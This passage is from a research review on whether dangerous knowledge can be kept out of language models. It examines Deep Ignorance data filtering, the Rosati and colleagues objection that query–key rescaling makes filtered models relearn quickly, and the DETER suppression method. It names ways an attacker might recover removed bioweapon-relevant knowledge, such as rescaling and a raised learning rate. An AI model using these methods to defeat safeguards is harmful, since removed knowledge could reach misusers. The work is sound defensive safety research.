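A model with one weight is enough to show this. Let its output be w, its target 1 and its loss ½(w − 1)². Suppose that training doesn't adjust w directly but adjusts another number, u, with w = cu. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to u is c(w − 1). A step of size η therefore changes u by −ηc(w − 1), and since w is c times u,

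change in w = −ηc²(w − 1).

Each step changes w a hundredth as much with c = 0.1 as with c = 1. If both models start at w = 0 and η is 0.1, the error halves in 7 steps with c = 1 and in 693 steps with c = 0.1. Neither model contained any information about the target beforehand, so stored knowledge can't explain the difference.

An attacker could cancel this particular slowdown by multiplying the learning rate by 100. Using Adam would also reduce the slowdown, since each step would change w by about cη, which is 10 times smaller rather than 100 times smaller.

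Rosati and colleagues confirmed the c² rule with a small trainable layer on top of a frozen language model. The layer initially output zero for every input, so its output held no information about the correct labels. Under the rule, cutting the scale from 0.0625 to 0.02 should have made learning 9.8 times slower, and the median time to reach 70% accuracy rose from 31 steps to 306. These results show that a lack of information in the output doesn't guarantee slow learning. Rosati and colleagues prove the same for information in the weights, which Deeb and Roger had used to define removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the removed facts.

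Transformers allow a similar change of scale. Each attention head computes a query for one token and a key for another, and uses only their product. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves this product unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the query weights then learn 64 times more slowly and the key weights 64 times faster, relative to their original scale. No single learning rate can cancel both effects, and the rule alone isn't enough to predict whether the whole model will learn faster or slower.

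### Is the filtering result an artefact?

Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned each model with plain gradient descent for 293 steps on 1,172 of the WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 100 others. These are averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median:

| Model | Query scale | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Steps to 60% training accuracy |
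|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one in training accuracy, and a different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper-resistance results "are simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". In their discussion, they make the milder claim that the findings limit what information removal can guarantee, but not the usefulness of filtering.

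Slowing a model down on purpose shows that parameterization can produce a gap in relearning speed, but not that it produced the gap between the two released models. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, although their theory implies that each model should be compared at its fastest. They also don't show that the two models' queries and keys differed in scale to begin with.

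The choice of questions is a further problem, because the test included the 405 that can be guessed from the options. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to get all of these right and taught it no biology. They make up 31.8% of the questions, so the filtered model would score

31.8% + 68.2% × 34.7% ≈ 55%,

and the same sum for the unfiltered model gives 61%. The best measured scores were 54% and 60%. Rescaling may therefore have mainly helped the filtered model learn to guess well, while its gap in knowledge remained. This is only a possible reading, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points.

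The two fine-tuning tests also used very different data, about 1,200 quiz questions in one and 305 million tokens of scientific papers in the other. Even so, a simple rescaling raised the filtered model's held-out score by about nine points in the same number of steps, so future tests of tamper resistance should include rescaling.

It is less clear how much rescaling matters with the optimisers that developers normally use. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that such changes affect every standard optimiser. But the effect was small in its test of a model with 354 million weights, trained with a version of Adam. A query–key rescaling that reached about tenfold in the last layer raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 23.5 to 23.9. That was a single long training run, and a short fine-tuning run might be more sensitive.

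The *Deep Ignorance* team doesn't appear to have replied to the objection, and no one seems to have tested it independently yet. O'Brien (2026) has said he worries his paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, but his concern is that attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model on relevant data or put the information in its prompt.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models to predict text about an unwanted subject badly while learning everything else. This gives a model a direct training signal about that subject, which filtering does not. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights.

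They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss, on the most medical of the removed documents. This step used five times the ordinary learning rate, or three times for the largest model.

To measure resistance to relearning, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until its loss on other PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model. They also tested applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining. RMU is an unlearning method that steers a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

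| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | General loss: filtering / DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13M | 0.17M | 0.39M | −0.03 / +0.02 |
| 224M | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.47M | −0.02 / +0.03 |
| 521M | 0.12M | 0.16M | 1.58M | −0.02 / +0.04 |
| 1,030M | 0.10M | 0.15M | 2.09M | −0.02 / +0.01 |

*The middle columns give the PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model, in millions. General loss is on ordinary text, relative to the unfiltered model.*

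DETER needed about 3 times as many tokens as filtering at the smallest model size and 20 times as many at the largest. It raised general loss by 0.03 to 0.06 compared with filtering alone. The damage to biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, was larger. On biology questions, the loss on the correct answer rose by 0.59 for the largest DETER model, compared with 0.44 for filtering.

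When Glarou and Jaggi strengthened the suppression, resistance at first rose a lot for little general loss, but further increases did more damage and added hardly any resistance. Larger models reached a higher level of resistance for the same general loss. They also trained on more text, in proportion to their size, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from size alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites related work on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering alone lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models.

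The protection was weak in absolute terms, since even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the largest model. Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens, whereas the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models were still behind after 305 million. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of target, which was the unfiltered model's performance on PubMed text. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model the style of medical papers as well as their content, and the unfiltered model had not been fine-tuned this way. When fine-tuning ended, the largest DETER model still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions, although it had matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text well before then.

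A model's performance on medicine before fine-tuning poorly predicted how long it would take to learn the subject. The largest RMU model started with a higher loss on medical questions than the DETER model but needed a fourteenth as many tokens to learn. In another test, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppression steps share the optimiser's running averages. This raised the initial loss on PubMed by 11.0 instead of 0.5, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, and the model was no more resistant to relearning.

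DETER also complicates the original hypothesis. The models that learned medicine most slowly had seen more medical text than the filtered models, because their suppression steps used medical documents. As with MLAC, slow learning alone can't show whether these models know less or have weights that are harder to train. Glarou and Jaggi leave that question to later work on the models' representations.

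### What relearning speed can show

Fast relearning is easier to interpret than slow relearning if the retraining data doesn't contain the answers. Although parameterization can change how quickly a model learns, it can't supply a fact missing from both the weights and the data. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the evidence from the circuit-broken model's recovery on Wikipedia articles.

Slow relearning is weak evidence that knowledge is absent. Rosati and colleagues trained a small BERT model to tell world news from business news and then made it unlearn the distinction. The model took an average of 252 steps to relearn it, while a pretrained model that had never been trained on the task needed 75. In one run, rescaling the unlearned model's queries and keys cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25 without changing its outputs.

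A model may also retain information about its earlier training that gives it almost no head start in relearning. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single weight that starts at 0, trains once on a target of +1 or −1, and then repeatedly on a target of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to ±0.1, and 50 more steps shrink it to about ±0.0005. The weight's sign still reveals the original target with certainty, but relearning that target takes almost exactly as long as learning it from 0.

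A test for absent knowledge therefore needs the usual controls, which are a matched model that never learned the material and an unrelated new task to check whether the model is slow to learn in general. The BERT control wasn't a close match, since its accuracy on other news categories was 34%, compared with 96% for the unlearned model. The tester should also search for the fastest way to retrain each model. Glarou and Jaggi did part of this by choosing the best learning rate and schedule for each model. That would cancel a uniform change of scale but not a query–key rescaling.

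The retraining data matters as much as the speed. The biology papers used to retrain the *Deep Ignorance* models came from the same body of work as the test questions, so fine-tuning could teach the answers directly. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this by retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. If a suppressed model recovered the held-out facts and a filtered model did not, even with the fastest retraining found for each, parameterization would be unlikely to explain the difference.
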